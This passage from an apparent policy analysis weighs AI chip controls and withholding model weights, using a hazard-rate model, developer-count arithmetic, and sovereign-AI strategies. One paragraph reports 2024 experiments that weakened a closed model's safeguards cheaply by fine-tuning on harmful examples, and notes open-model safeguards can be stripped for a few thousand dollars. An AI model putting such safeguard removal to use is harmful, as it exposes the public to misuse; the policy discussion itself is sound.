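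Gomes worries that restrictions move risky activity to places where nobody monitors it. He cites smuggling and a 2025 survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling cases are good evidence that chip controls push some trade underground. The survey is weaker evidence because the employees were breaking their employers' rules, not a government's. Neither shows that controls increase the total risk.

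Withholding model weights raises a similar problem, which Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes mathematically. Suppose that skilled attackers and ordinary defenders are both waiting to get something as good as a restricted model. If a group has a constant chance λ per year of getting a substitute, its probability of having one after t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year 61 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model would therefore help a larger share of defenders than attackers, because more defenders would still lack one. But it would also help unskilled criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model, and nobody could recall it.

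The rates in Commey's model are assumptions, and each of his four release policies, from strict control to nearly unrestricted publication, performs best under some of them. The model is useful for showing what a government would need to measure before claiming that secrecy gives defenders more time.

The same arithmetic applies to the number of developers. Suppose each developer works independently and has a constant chance of publishing a comparable model, averaging once every four years. With four developers, the average wait for the first release is one year. A fifth shortens it to about ten months, so preventing that developer from starting delays the first release by about two months. With only one developer, the average wait would be four years. Developers actually learn from each other, but the example shows why stopping one newcomer achieves little when several others already publish.

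Fewer independent developers could also mean less scrutiny. CAISI downloaded the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and tested the model on its own servers. It found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, so the test showed a risk of open weights as well as their value for scrutiny. Outside researchers can repeat such tests on an open model, but they need the company's permission for full access to a closed one.

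Keeping weights private does not fully protect a model's safeguards either. Gomes cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service. A company can monitor or close that kind of service, but the House committees estimate that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest published model for a few thousand dollars.

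### Would restricted countries build their own AI?

Countries that fear losing access may try to build "sovereign AI" that no foreign government can take away. This could defeat a policy meant to limit the number of developers. But countries wanted independence before BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates already had ambitious national plans, and countries have continued such projects since the Commerce Department dropped the rule.

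Most countries have little AI computing infrastructure to build on. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, whom Gomes cites, found that 39 countries hosted public cloud data centers in 2024 and only 30 of them offered the kind of chips used for AI. China and the United States had 49 cloud regions with such chips, almost as many as the 52 in all other countries combined.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to control how models run at home rather than compete in training. They also recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a reserve and share large computing projects with their neighbours. Under this strategy, a country might respond to chip limits by downloading Kimi K3 and running it on a modest national cluster. It would then depend less on American companies and more on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models, though it would not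 become a frontier developer itself.
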